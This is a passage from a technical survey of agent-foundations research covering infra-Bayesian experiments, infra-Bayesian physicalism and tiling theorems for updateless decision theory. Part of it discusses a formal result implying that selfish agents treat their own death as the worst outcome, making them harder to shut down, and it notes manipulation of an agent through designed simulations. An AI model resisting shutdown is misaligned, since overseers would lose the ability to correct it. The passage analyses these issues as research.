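This is a weak test of the Bayesian approach, since few Bayesians would start out certain of an extreme case. Aryal and colleagues concede that a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second arm, whose average chance is 0.6 against 0.5 for the first. They argue that the range alone doesn't determine a prior, so somebody has to pick one. But the experiment doesn't include an agent from robust reinforcement learning, an older field that also plans for the worst case over a set of models. Such an agent would need no prior either and would pull the same arm.

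The result is also a little awkward for the infra-Bayesian agent, because it maximises its worst-case *reward* while the experiment reports worst-case *regret*. An agent that pulled the second arm five times out of eight, at random, would have a lower worst-case regret:

$$\tfrac58\times0.3=\tfrac38\times0.5\approx0.19\text{ per round}.$$

Its guaranteed reward would fall only from 0.40 to about 0.36.

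The infra-Bayesian agent would never switch to the first arm, even if that arm kept giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chance of reward as soon as the agent pulled it. The agent never switches because they gave it a single loose hypothesis, without the more optimistic models that would let a learner of Appel and Kosoy's kind switch.

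### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

The third experiment uses small prizes. The transparent box holds 1 dollar, and the opaque box holds 10 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Let $p$ be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box, and let $\alpha$ be the predictor's accuracy, from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfection. The predictor reads the policy and predicts one box with probability

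$$q=p\,(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

The agent gets the 10 dollars with probability $q$ whichever action it draws, and one more dollar whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

$$10q+(1-p)=11-10\alpha+p\,(20\alpha-11).$$

The reward rises with $p$ when $20\alpha-11$ is positive, that is, when $\alpha>0.55$. Above that accuracy, the best policy always takes one box, and below it the best policy always takes both. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.50 dollars. With the traditional prizes of a thousand and a million dollars, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.5005, so taking one box would be best even with a predictor barely better than chance.

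At each predictor accuracy, the agent chose the best policy, based on averages over 1,000 episodes. If the predictor is 90% accurate, for example, the best policy earns 9 dollars on average, while a causal decision theorist, who always takes both boxes, earns 2. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policies in two related problems, including Death in Damascus, where a traveller must choose a city and Death tries to predict which. Some versions of these problems require the agent to randomise.

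Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the policy, so it did not have to learn them. This left no uncertainty over which to take a worst case. The agent only had to maximise the formula above, which any program that searches over policies could do. The implementation doesn't need the infinite reward used in the theory, because its programmers wrote the predictor's response directly into the agent's beliefs.

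Aryal and colleagues also argue that their agent takes one box for the right reason, unlike an agent using evidential decision theory, which they say misrepresents the causal structure. The experiment can't show this, because an evidential agent expects $10\alpha$ dollars from one box and $10(1-\alpha)+1$ from both, so it also changes its choice at $\alpha = 0.55$. A test on XOR blackmail, where the two theories disagree, would have distinguished them.

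The problem would be much harder for a learner. As in Garrabrant's example with exploration, the prediction doesn't depend on which action the agent draws, so an agent that keeps a running average of the reward for each action will tend to drift towards taking both boxes. Against a perfect predictor, it would end up with 1 dollar a round instead of 10. To meet the goal in SPAR's listing, an infra-Bayesian agent would have to learn from its rewards that the prediction depends on its policy.

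### The better arm may be a trap

Only the fourth experiment combines learning with Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, pulling the 0.7 arm occasionally incurs a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 rounds. Each pull of the 0.7 arm in a risky world would then have an expected value of $0.7-10=-9.3$, which is 9.6 lower than that of the 0.3 arm. In a safe world, each pull of the 0.3 arm has an expected value 0.4 lower than that of the 0.7 arm.

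All the agents assign ordinary probabilities to which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether it is. A greedy agent always pulls the arm it currently values most. A Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then acts as if that hypothesis were true.

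| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
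| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids it. Its median regret in the mostly risky setting corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm. The regret of 144 corresponds to 15 pulls, which could happen if the trapped arm rarely gives a reward at first and so looks like the harmless one.

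A greedy Bayesian agent that wrongly believes the world is almost certainly safe has a median regret equivalent to about 63 pulls of the trap. It learns that the world is unsafe when the first catastrophe occurs, because safe worlds never produce one, but by then it has usually pulled the trap dozens of times. In more than a third of runs, no catastrophe occurs, and the agent may keep pulling the trap almost to the end.

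In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm in about 99 of 100 rounds. It can't discover its mistake by pulling that arm, because the arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds. Its median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian with the right prior, which Aryal and colleagues attribute to its caution.

The gap between 9.6 and 609.6 depends on a very bad prior. The Bayesian who failed gave the risky world a probability of 1% when the true probability was 99%. If a Bayesian gives the risky world probability $r$, the better arm is worth $0.7-10r$, against 0.3 for the other arm, so she avoids the better arm as soon as $r$ exceeds 4%. A Bayesian who gave the two kinds of world even odds would therefore be just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

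The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to choose $r$, but its designers still had to choose which worlds to include, and its behaviour can be very sensitive to that choice. Suppose they had added a third kind of world, in which the *worse* arm has the trap. The worst case would then be −9.3 for the better arm and −9.7 for the worse one. An agent that knew which arm was which and had to pick one of them would now pick the better arm, even though it might have the trap. A Bayesian could give the third world a tiny probability and behave as before, but an agent with Knightian uncertainty about that world can't.

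### Regret, states and follow-up work

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret remains linear, so it can keep falling short by the same amount every round. They measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, which no agent can match when an adversary sets the odds. Appel and Kosoy's bounds can grow more slowly, but they measure regret only against what a true hypothesis guarantees. By that standard, the agent in the second experiment has no regret, since its hypothesis guarantees 0.4 a round and it earns at least that.

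The experiments also provide little evidence about the update rule that distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from simpler worst-case methods. The rule reduces to Bayes' theorem in the first experiment, cannot change the choice in the second and has nothing to update in the third. In the fourth, Aryal and colleagues didn't include an agent that conditions each measure separately, so the results don't show whether keeping a record of the branches that did not happen made a difference. The earlier coin example, in which separate conditioning makes an agent abandon its plan, would be a natural test.

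The implementation handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. It has no states, so it could not plan for the tigers in the earlier example, although *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* already provides the mathematics for doing so. Aryal and colleagues say that some follow-up work is under way, and name decisions over several steps as a priority. Continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation, which most modern reinforcement learning relies on, remain open problems.

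In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi judged the general guarantees then provable for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that infra-Bayesianism was a step in the right direction. Appel and Kosoy have since proved stronger bounds, but these don't carry over to the 2026 agent because it doesn't use their algorithm. Aryal and colleagues have published their code, but as of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or critique of the experiments.

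## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: beliefs about which computations are run

The infra-Bayesian agents described so far have hypotheses about their own actions and observations. Such a hypothesis might predict what a camera will show after each action, without describing the camera or its location. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, call these agents Cartesian. They propose an agent whose hypotheses describe whole universes. This agent has to work out where, if anywhere, each universe runs the agent's program.

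### A privileged viewpoint

The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so a Cartesian agent needs a bridge rule to predict its camera's pixels from them. The rule specifies where the agent is in the universe and how to translate physical states into observations. Kosoy and Appel suspect that it takes more bits to write down than the laws themselves. Favouring simple descriptions of the agent's observations is therefore different from favouring simple physics. Before seeing any data, the agent considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally long.

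Some absurd hypotheses also become simple to describe. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of a hypothesis that a fundamental constant of physics will double if every pixel of the agent's camera turns the same colour. Putting a towel over the camera could meet that condition, but it should not make anyone doubt physics. Suppose it takes 20 bits to add this exception to a description of the agent's observations. Each bit halves the prior weight, so the exception gets about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no evidence can count against it until the pixels match. A description in terms of particles would have to specify the camera atom by atom to state the same exception. If that took 1,000 bits, the exception's weight would be about $10^{-301}$ of that of ordinary physics.

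A Cartesian agent also cannot treat its own existence as evidence. People believe in evolution partly because it explains how they came to exist, but a Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted, so it cannot reason this way. It may also be open to manipulation. Kosoy and Appel imagine a superintelligence in some hypothetical universe running many simulations of the agent's surroundings, designed to have very short bridge rules. The agent could become almost certain that it is in a simulation, and then act as the superintelligence wants.

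An agent that has to act can learn much more slowly than one that only predicts, so a bridge rule may take very long to learn even if it is at most a few thousand bits long. Solomonoff's method, which only predicts, learns a thousand-bit fact after about a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions. But an agent that is rewarded only for entering the right password needs about 500,000 attempts on average to find a 20-bit password, and about 500 million to find a 30-bit one.

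### One belief about programs and physics

The new agent considers a finite set of programs. A *computational universe* is a list of outputs, one for each program. If there are two programs with one-bit outputs, there are four such lists, and only one is correct. Kosoy and Appel write $\Gamma$ for the set of all such lists and $\Phi$ for the set of possible states of the physical universe. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of probability distributions over pairs of a list and a physical state. (Strictly, the probabilities may add up to less than 1, much as in the constructions for Newcomb's problem.) Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one can describe the world as quantum fields and another as tables and chairs.

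A single belief thus covers facts about both programs and physics. For example, under the hypothesis that a certain calculator displays the output of a program that multiplies 7 by 9, an agent can learn the output by reading the display, or learn what the display will show by running the program itself.

The hypothesis doesn't yet specify which programs the universe runs. The bridge transform derives this by adding a third component, a set $\alpha$ of computational universes, which are the lists of program outputs compatible with everything physical. If all the lists in $\alpha$ give 63 for 7×9, the universe runs that multiplication somewhere. If some give 63 and others 42, nothing physical depends on the answer. As Ogren puts it, nobody ever calculated it or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. In an intermediate case with two one-bit programs, $\alpha$ might consist of the lists 00 and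 11, so the physical world depends on whether the two outputs match but not on what they are.

A distribution over lists, sets $\alpha$ and physical states belongs to the bridge transform of $\Theta$ if it meets two conditions:

1. The correct list is always in $\alpha$.
2. Suppose we change the correct list by any fixed rule, drop the cases where the new list is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must still belong to $\Theta$.

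The second condition means that if a program's output makes no physical difference, the hypothesis allows that output to change while everything else stays the same.

### A universe with one program and one lamp

Consider a universe with a lamp and a single program that outputs 0 or 1. The hypothesis assigns no probabilities to the output, but it does specify how likely the lamp is to be on for each output:

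| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Largest share without running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Off | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the output is 1, and consider the cases where the universe does not run the program. By the second condition, the hypothesis must still allow these cases if we change their output to 0. The probability that the program is not run and the lamp is on is therefore at most 0.2, the probability that the lamp is on when the output is 0. The probability that the program is not run and the lamp is off is at most 0.1, the probability that the lamp is off when the output is 1. Adding the two bounds, the probability that the universe does not run the program is at most 0.3.

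Kosoy and Appel prove this in general for one program with one output bit. If $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs, then the largest possible probability that the program does not run is

$$\sum_x \min\bigl(\phi_0(x),\phi_1(x)\bigr)=1-d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, the distance is 1 and the universe certainly runs the program. If the lamp behaves the same way for both outputs, the distance is 0 and the program may not run at all.

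The bridge transform gives only an upper limit on the probability that a program does *not* run. It always allows that the program runs, even if the lamp doesn't depend on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel chose this because a closer look at the universe might reveal a small detail, such as scratches on the lamp, that does depend on the output.

### How the agent finds itself

The programs include the agent's own source code $G$. For each history $h$ of actions and observations, $G(h)$ is the program that computes the agent's next action. The agent is located wherever the universe runs $G$, and its possible experiences are the histories on which $G$ runs, so it needs no bridge rule.

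To choose a policy, the agent has to consider what would happen if $G$ behaved in different ways. Updateless decision theory would suppose that $G$ follows the policy on every possible history. Kosoy and Appel object that this makes the agent responsible for copies that someone has started with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. They count a history as real only if the universe also runs $G$ on every earlier part of it, and $G$ really chose the actions it remembers. They also assume that the agent's computer works correctly. A policy $\pi$ then has the value

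$$L(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[L(y,\alpha)\bigr],$$

where $y$ is the correct list and $\theta$ ranges over the members of the bridge transform in which $G$ follows $\pi$ on all real histories. $L$ is a loss, so the maximum is the worst case. If the agent has several hypotheses, it applies the transform to each of them and averages the results with prior weights before it looks for the worst case. Kosoy and Appel call the rule for real histories tentative.

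This lets the agent reason about its own existence. As Ogren explains, the agent's choices make little difference under hypotheses in which its code rarely runs, so it mainly plans for hypotheses in which its code is more likely to run.

The loss depends only on which programs run and what they output. A loss defined on physical states would need to be reinterpreted when the agent learned better physics. For example, a paperclip maximiser that came to describe the world in terms of quantum fields would have to work out which states of those fields contain paperclips. An agent whose loss depends on programs could value diamonds through programs that simulate a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. A history with many diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the programs that compute that history, whatever the universe is made of. Kosoy and Appel don't know how to extend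 this to theories of physics that involve chance.

For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the relevant program is $G$. Kosoy and Appel prove that this agent has the same losses as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent if there is a clear boundary between agent and environment and the universe runs $G$ only on histories that really happen. The losses differ when, for example, a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, because the physicalist agent counts that simulation among its own experiences.

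### Program outputs without market prices

A physicalist agent has to leave some program outputs without any probability, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence. Suppose a hypothesis says that the program in the lamp universe definitely outputs 1. If the universe did not run the program, the hypothesis would still have to allow the result of changing the output to 0. It rules that result out, so it implies that the universe runs the program, even if the lamp never depends on it. In a comment on the proposal, Kosoy says that ordinary Bayesian hypotheses generally have much the same effect, implying that more or less every program is always running. A logical inductor's probability for a sentence does not imply that any program is running, because logical induction does not represent where in the world anyone computes the answer.

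The agents also differ in how they learn. A logical inductor waits for a deductive process to prove sentences in a fixed order, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes as "bound to be astronomically inefficient". A physicalist agent, like the metacognitive agents on which it builds, can choose which programs to run, and its goals can affect that choice. If its goals treat a person's suffering as bad, it has a reason not to simulate a suffering person in detail, because it would consider the suffering equally bad whether the program ran in a brain or in its own computer. It can still use rough reasoning to narrow down what the simulation would show. Ogren warns that this reluctance to run some simulations may get in the way of learning.

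Infra-Bayesian physicalism deals only with a finite set of programs. It also has no theorem about how the agent's beliefs about their outputs improve over time.

### Can a computation be worse than nothing?

The bridge transform never rules out that a program runs, which puts a strange restriction on the agent's values. Suppose the program in the lamp universe simulates a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 5 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case is always that the program runs, so the agent expects a loss of 5 whatever the lamp does. It has no reason to prevent the simulation, because it can never believe that it has succeeded.

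Kosoy and Appel show that, for the same reason, any loss function gives the same results as one under which running more programs never makes things worse. They call this the monotonicity principle. In the comments, Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Under the principle, having both experiences must be at least as good for the agent as having either alone, and having neither must be the worst outcome, even if the agent hates both colours.

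For selfish agents, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of themselves can never do harm. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For agents that care about the world, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters. People disagree when they imagine worlds so full of suffering that nonexistence would be better.

Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, roughly from most to least plausible:

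- Human beings are not perfect physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be, so their values need not obey the principle.
- The formalism is wrong in some way.
- Nobody can be sure that death is the end. Someone who prefers death to a terrible life may really be giving some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle is right, and we should accept what follows from it.

None of these responses is very satisfying. The afterlife response, for instance, turns a preference that people report clearly into a factual belief that many of them deny. In a review about a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the framework, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

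### The 2025 revision

Ogren presents a new version of the bridge transform, called the conservative bridge transform, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It starts from the original transform and keeps only the members in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows. A few more steps turn these into a valid belief state. In the lamp universe, the probability that the program does not run is now exactly 0.3 instead of at most 0.3. The agent that assigns a loss of 5 to the simulation expects a loss of 3.5, and if the lamp doesn't depend on the program, it expects no loss. It can therefore prefer a universe without the simulation. The loss function of a selfish agent with several copies can also take more forms, whereas in the original proposal it depended only on the copy that was best off.

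Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar change in 2021 but were wary of it. They wanted the bridge transform to only eliminate possibilities when an agent makes a hypothesis more precise, and the change breaks this property. Ogren gives a counterexample for the conservative transform. If the agent knows nothing about how a program's output relates to the physical world, the transform confidently implies that they are unconnected, so the program doesn't run. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program does run, which the vaguer belief had ruled out.

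Kosoy and Appel expected the loss of this property to harm learning in some way. Nobody can yet say whether it does, because the framework has no learning theory, which Ogren calls its biggest gap. Researchers still have to define regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible, and prove bounds on it. Until then, the complaint that Cartesian agents learn too slowly doesn't show that physicalist agents would learn faster. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the monotonicity problem as seemingly solved, and another renames the framework Formal Computational Realism.

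### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy has also used the framework to sketch a way of building an AI system that pursues its user's goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy first called PreDCA and later renamed Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the system would use the bridge transform to find out which programs run, then pick out those that behave like agents, meaning that they serve some goal well without the goal being too contrived. It would identify the user as the agent with which it has the closest two-way causal contact from the start, such as a person who reads its terminal while it watches them through a camera. It would infer what the user wants from the user's program as it was before the system could influence it, then choose the policy with the highest expected utility by that standard.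 The protocol is still informal. The test for agents is a proposal whose properties are mostly unknown. Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goals, up to minor differences, but this is false as stated, although other versions might be true. Nobody has proved that the protocol would serve its user, or found an algorithm that could carry it out in a reasonable time.

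## Trusting a later self or another reasoner: tiling theorems

An agent that is part of its world can rewrite its own program or build another agent to act for it. If it trusts its later self, it has no reason to rewrite itself. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it does not prefer to remove it from its later self, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust precisely by splitting an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to make any change, from a given list, to how the later one decides. The definition also works for separate agents, such as people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, or an AI system that has to let people correct it or shut it down.

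Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, does not tile in Newcomb's problem. If the agent can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it, the theory recommends becoming an agent that takes one box, because the rewrite causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. A decision theory that recommends its own replacement is in some sense inconsistent, so Demski and colleagues also treat tiling as a test of rationality.

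### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a theory $T$ such as Peano arithmetic, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general argument that if $T$ proves an action safe, the action *is* safe.

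Löb's theorem, which produced the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, blocks this step. If an agent could prove in $T$ that opening the valve is safe whenever $T$ proves that it is, the agent could also prove in $T$ that opening the valve is safe, whatever the valve does. If it could do this for every sentence, it could prove that $0=1$. On LessWrong, this inability to trust a successor with the same axioms is called the Löbian obstacle.

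The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, let $T_1$ add the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_9$, which can approve one that reasons in $T_8$. The tenth successor reasons in $T_0$ and can't approve another this way. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, which is bad for agents that are supposed to improve themselves.

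Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent can be very confident that its later judgements will be good without this confidence forcing it to believe any particular claim. Armstrong did not prove that any such agent tiles. Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach, partly because he expects probabilistic results to be strong enough and partly because he thinks expected value better describes how agents act.

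### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in 2009. An agent that follows it already does what it would have wanted to commit to doing, so it should not need to bind its later self. But Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for the theory before their own.

Let a policy $\pi$ assign an action to every observation $o$, let $A_o$ be the actions available after $o$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy the agent actually follows. Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time:

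$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a\in A_o}\ \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\bigr].$$

The expectation of the utility $u$ uses the prior $p$, even though the agent has already seen $o$. The condition $\pi^*(o)=a$ is a sentence about the agent itself, meaning "I do $a$ when I see $o$". The agent must still be unsure whether this sentence is true, because the expected utility of an action it was certain not to take would be undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem.

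Demski and colleagues illustrate the rule with counterfactual mugging at lower stakes. The predictor asks for 10 dollars after heads, and pays 100 after tails if the agent would have paid. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12\times100-\tfrac12\times10=45\text{ dollars},$$

and refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on heads sees only a loss of 10 dollars and refuses. UDT 1.0 still evaluates the payment from before the toss, so it pays.

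UDT 1.0 can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. In another example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 dollars if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It remembers these rules throughout.

Suppose the agent thinks its other press will be red with probability $r$, whatever it does now. Red is then worth $5r$ and green is worth $10(1-r)$, so it presses red if $r$ is above $2/3$. At $r=0.9$, red is worth 4.50 dollars and green only 1 dollar. If the agent reasons the same way both times, it gets 5 dollars instead of 10. This happens because the agent knows which press is which. If the two situations looked identical, a single action would determine both presses and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

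Dai's 2010 revision, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[u\mid \pi^*=\pi\bigr].$$

It compares the four possible pairs of presses, finds that green twice pays most, and presses green both times.

### Three theorems about updateless agents

To state their theorems, Demski and colleagues mark some actions as self-modifying. Such an action fixes what the agent will do after certain other observations. Each one is paired with a pretend version that looks the same to any onlooker but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so. The *effective policy* replaces every self-modifying action with its pretend version and includes the behaviour that the self-modification would have forced.

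**Theorem 1.** UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if the agent expects the same utility from any two policies with the same effective behaviour. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Policy Fairness. The theorem follows directly because every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that modifies nothing and has the same expected utility.

Policy Fairness still allows the world to contain predictors, since they can respond to what the agent would do. It excludes a sponsor who pays robots to actually rewire themselves and can tell if they are pretending. That seems reasonable, but the assumption also excludes the more ordinary case of a rewrite that produces the same behaviour with less computation. Thinking takes a bounded agent time and energy, so such a rewrite would be worth more, and the agent would have a good reason to make it.

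Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with Theorem 1 because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self. They want results that respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a later self whose actions it can't predict. UDT 1.0 seems more suitable because it considers each choice separately while uncertain about the others.

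**Theorem 2.** UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination. Policy Coordination is the assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, considered separately, looks at least as good to the agent as the action the agent actually takes.

The button game violates Policy Coordination. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but at $r=0.9$ each green press looks worse than a red one. Suppose the agent gets a third option at its first press: pressing green and rewiring itself to press green the second time. That is worth 10 dollars, against 4.50 for red, so the agent rewires itself. Policy Coordination excludes such cases by assuming, in effect, that the agent's separate choices are already coordinated. Demski and colleagues call it "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

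**Theorem 3.** The last theorem reaches the same conclusion as Theorem 2 from five assumptions that require the agent to reason about its own decision procedure:

- *Limited Self-Modification:* a self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice, and can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness:* the action is worth the same as its lookalike would be if the other choice already were what the modification would make it.
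- *Faith in Joint Argmax:* suppose the agent knows only that its other choice will be the one that belongs to the best pair of choices. It must expect at least as much utility as it would if it knew which choice that was.
- *Action Coordination:* the agent is certain that the best choice in the other situation, considered alone, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure:* the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will choose.

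The proof starts with any self-modifying action and replaces it step by step:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the action is worth as much as its lookalike combined with the choice it would have forced.
2. This combination is worth no more than the best pair of choices.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, combined with "whatever belongs to the best pair" later.
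4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace "whatever belongs to the best pair" with "whatever UDT 1.0 would choose".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 would choose, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action.

The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary one. The agent never had to predict its later choice, so the theorem formally satisfies the Vingean principle.

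The button game is still excluded. Its payoffs make it obvious that the best pair is green twice. If the agent were certain that its other self used UDT 1.0, and that UDT 1.0 would choose the press belonging to the best pair, it would be certain that its other self would press green. An agent with $r=0.9$ isn't certain of that, so it can't satisfy both assumptions.

Faith in Joint Argmax is also very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Suppose an agent believes that a particular knight move later in the game would give it a 60% chance of winning, but expects only 55% from "whatever I work out to be best", because it worries that it will miscalculate. It would prefer to fix the knight move now. The assumption removes this motive by requiring the agent to expect at least 60% from its unspecified later choice.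 The agent could also expect 90%, so the theorem covers agents that badly overrate their later selves. It shows only that an agent with this faith has no motive to interfere, whether or not its trust is justified.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and describe the limits on self-modification as "obviously severe". They expect to relax these limits, though perhaps not completely for an agent that has to learn. A permanent modification has consequences that the agent will never finish observing. The theorem also requires the agent to have accurate expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a consistent way to do this in 2013, but no program can carry it out in practice.

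### What counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking

A more realistic theorem would cover agents that are unsure of the results of their own calculations. The second half of *Understanding Trust* considers how one might build such a theorem on logical induction. An updateless agent that used a logical inductor's early prices as its prior would bind itself to commitments that made no sense.

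Demski and colleagues approach this through a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses first. After tails, the predictor might consider only what the agent would have done following the practice tosses it actually saw. Paying is then worthwhile if the probability $h$ of heads satisfies

$$100\,(1-h)>10\,h,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h<\tfrac{10}{11}.$$

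The agent should pay after eight heads in eight practice tosses, when $h$ is $9/10$, but refuse after ten heads in ten, when $h$ is $11/12$.

Alternatively, the predictor might consider all the practice tosses the agent could have seen, and pay the 100 dollars with probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying across them. The agent should then pay regardless of what the practice tosses show, and it averages 45 dollars as before. So an updateless agent uses evidence exactly when the predictor does.

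Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, which would reduce the harm done by a poor prior. The agent should act as if it had updated on those results, unless its choice affects the probabilities or payoffs of branches where its calculations came out differently.

They still have to define an observation for an agent that is only thinking, and they suggest using the agent's complete list of current beliefs. But a sentence stating all of a day's prices is far too long for a logical inductor to have priced by that day, so the agent has no sensible probabilities for its possible observations.

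Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification called Bayesian logical induction, which adds rules for these long sentences. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be $Q$, its probability for any sentence $\phi$ must be the price $Q$ gives to $\phi$. Today's price must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

$$P_{n-1}(\phi)=\sum_{Q}P_{n-1}(Q_n=Q)\,Q[\phi].$$

For example, if tomorrow's price will be 0.3 with probability 2/3 and 0.6 with probability 1/3, today's price must be 0.4. Each day's change in prices is then an ordinary Bayesian update on the new price list.

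However, the rules are too permissive, because an agent could satisfy them by being certain every day that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability 0 to every change in its beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make an updateless agent workable here. One such condition, from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a property holds of everything should also believe it holds of each particular thing, even when the sentence saying so is very long. Demski and Soto had worked out an updateless theory for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

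### Eisenstat's result for logical inductors

Eisenstat had earlier proved a restricted tiling result for an agent that uses a logical inductor and does update. Each day $t$ the agent chooses action 0 or 1. A known, computable function $U$ gives the utility of every infinite sequence of actions, and later actions matter less and less. The agent compares the market's expected utility for each action, given its past actions and assuming that it will choose later actions in its usual way. Eisenstat rescales the utilities each day so that the comparison does not become trivial as the stakes shrink.

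Let $B$ be any efficient program that outputs a sequence of actions $b_1,b_2,\dots$. The theorem compares the agent's own choices with a plan to follow $B$ for a while and then return to its own choices. For a fixed number of steps $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[U(\text{past},\ \text{own choices})\bigr]\ \gtrsim\ \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[U(\text{past},\ b_t,\dots,b_{t+c},\ \text{own choices})\bigr],$$

where $\gtrsim$ allows an error that shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The agent eventually sees nothing to gain from handing its next few choices to $B$.

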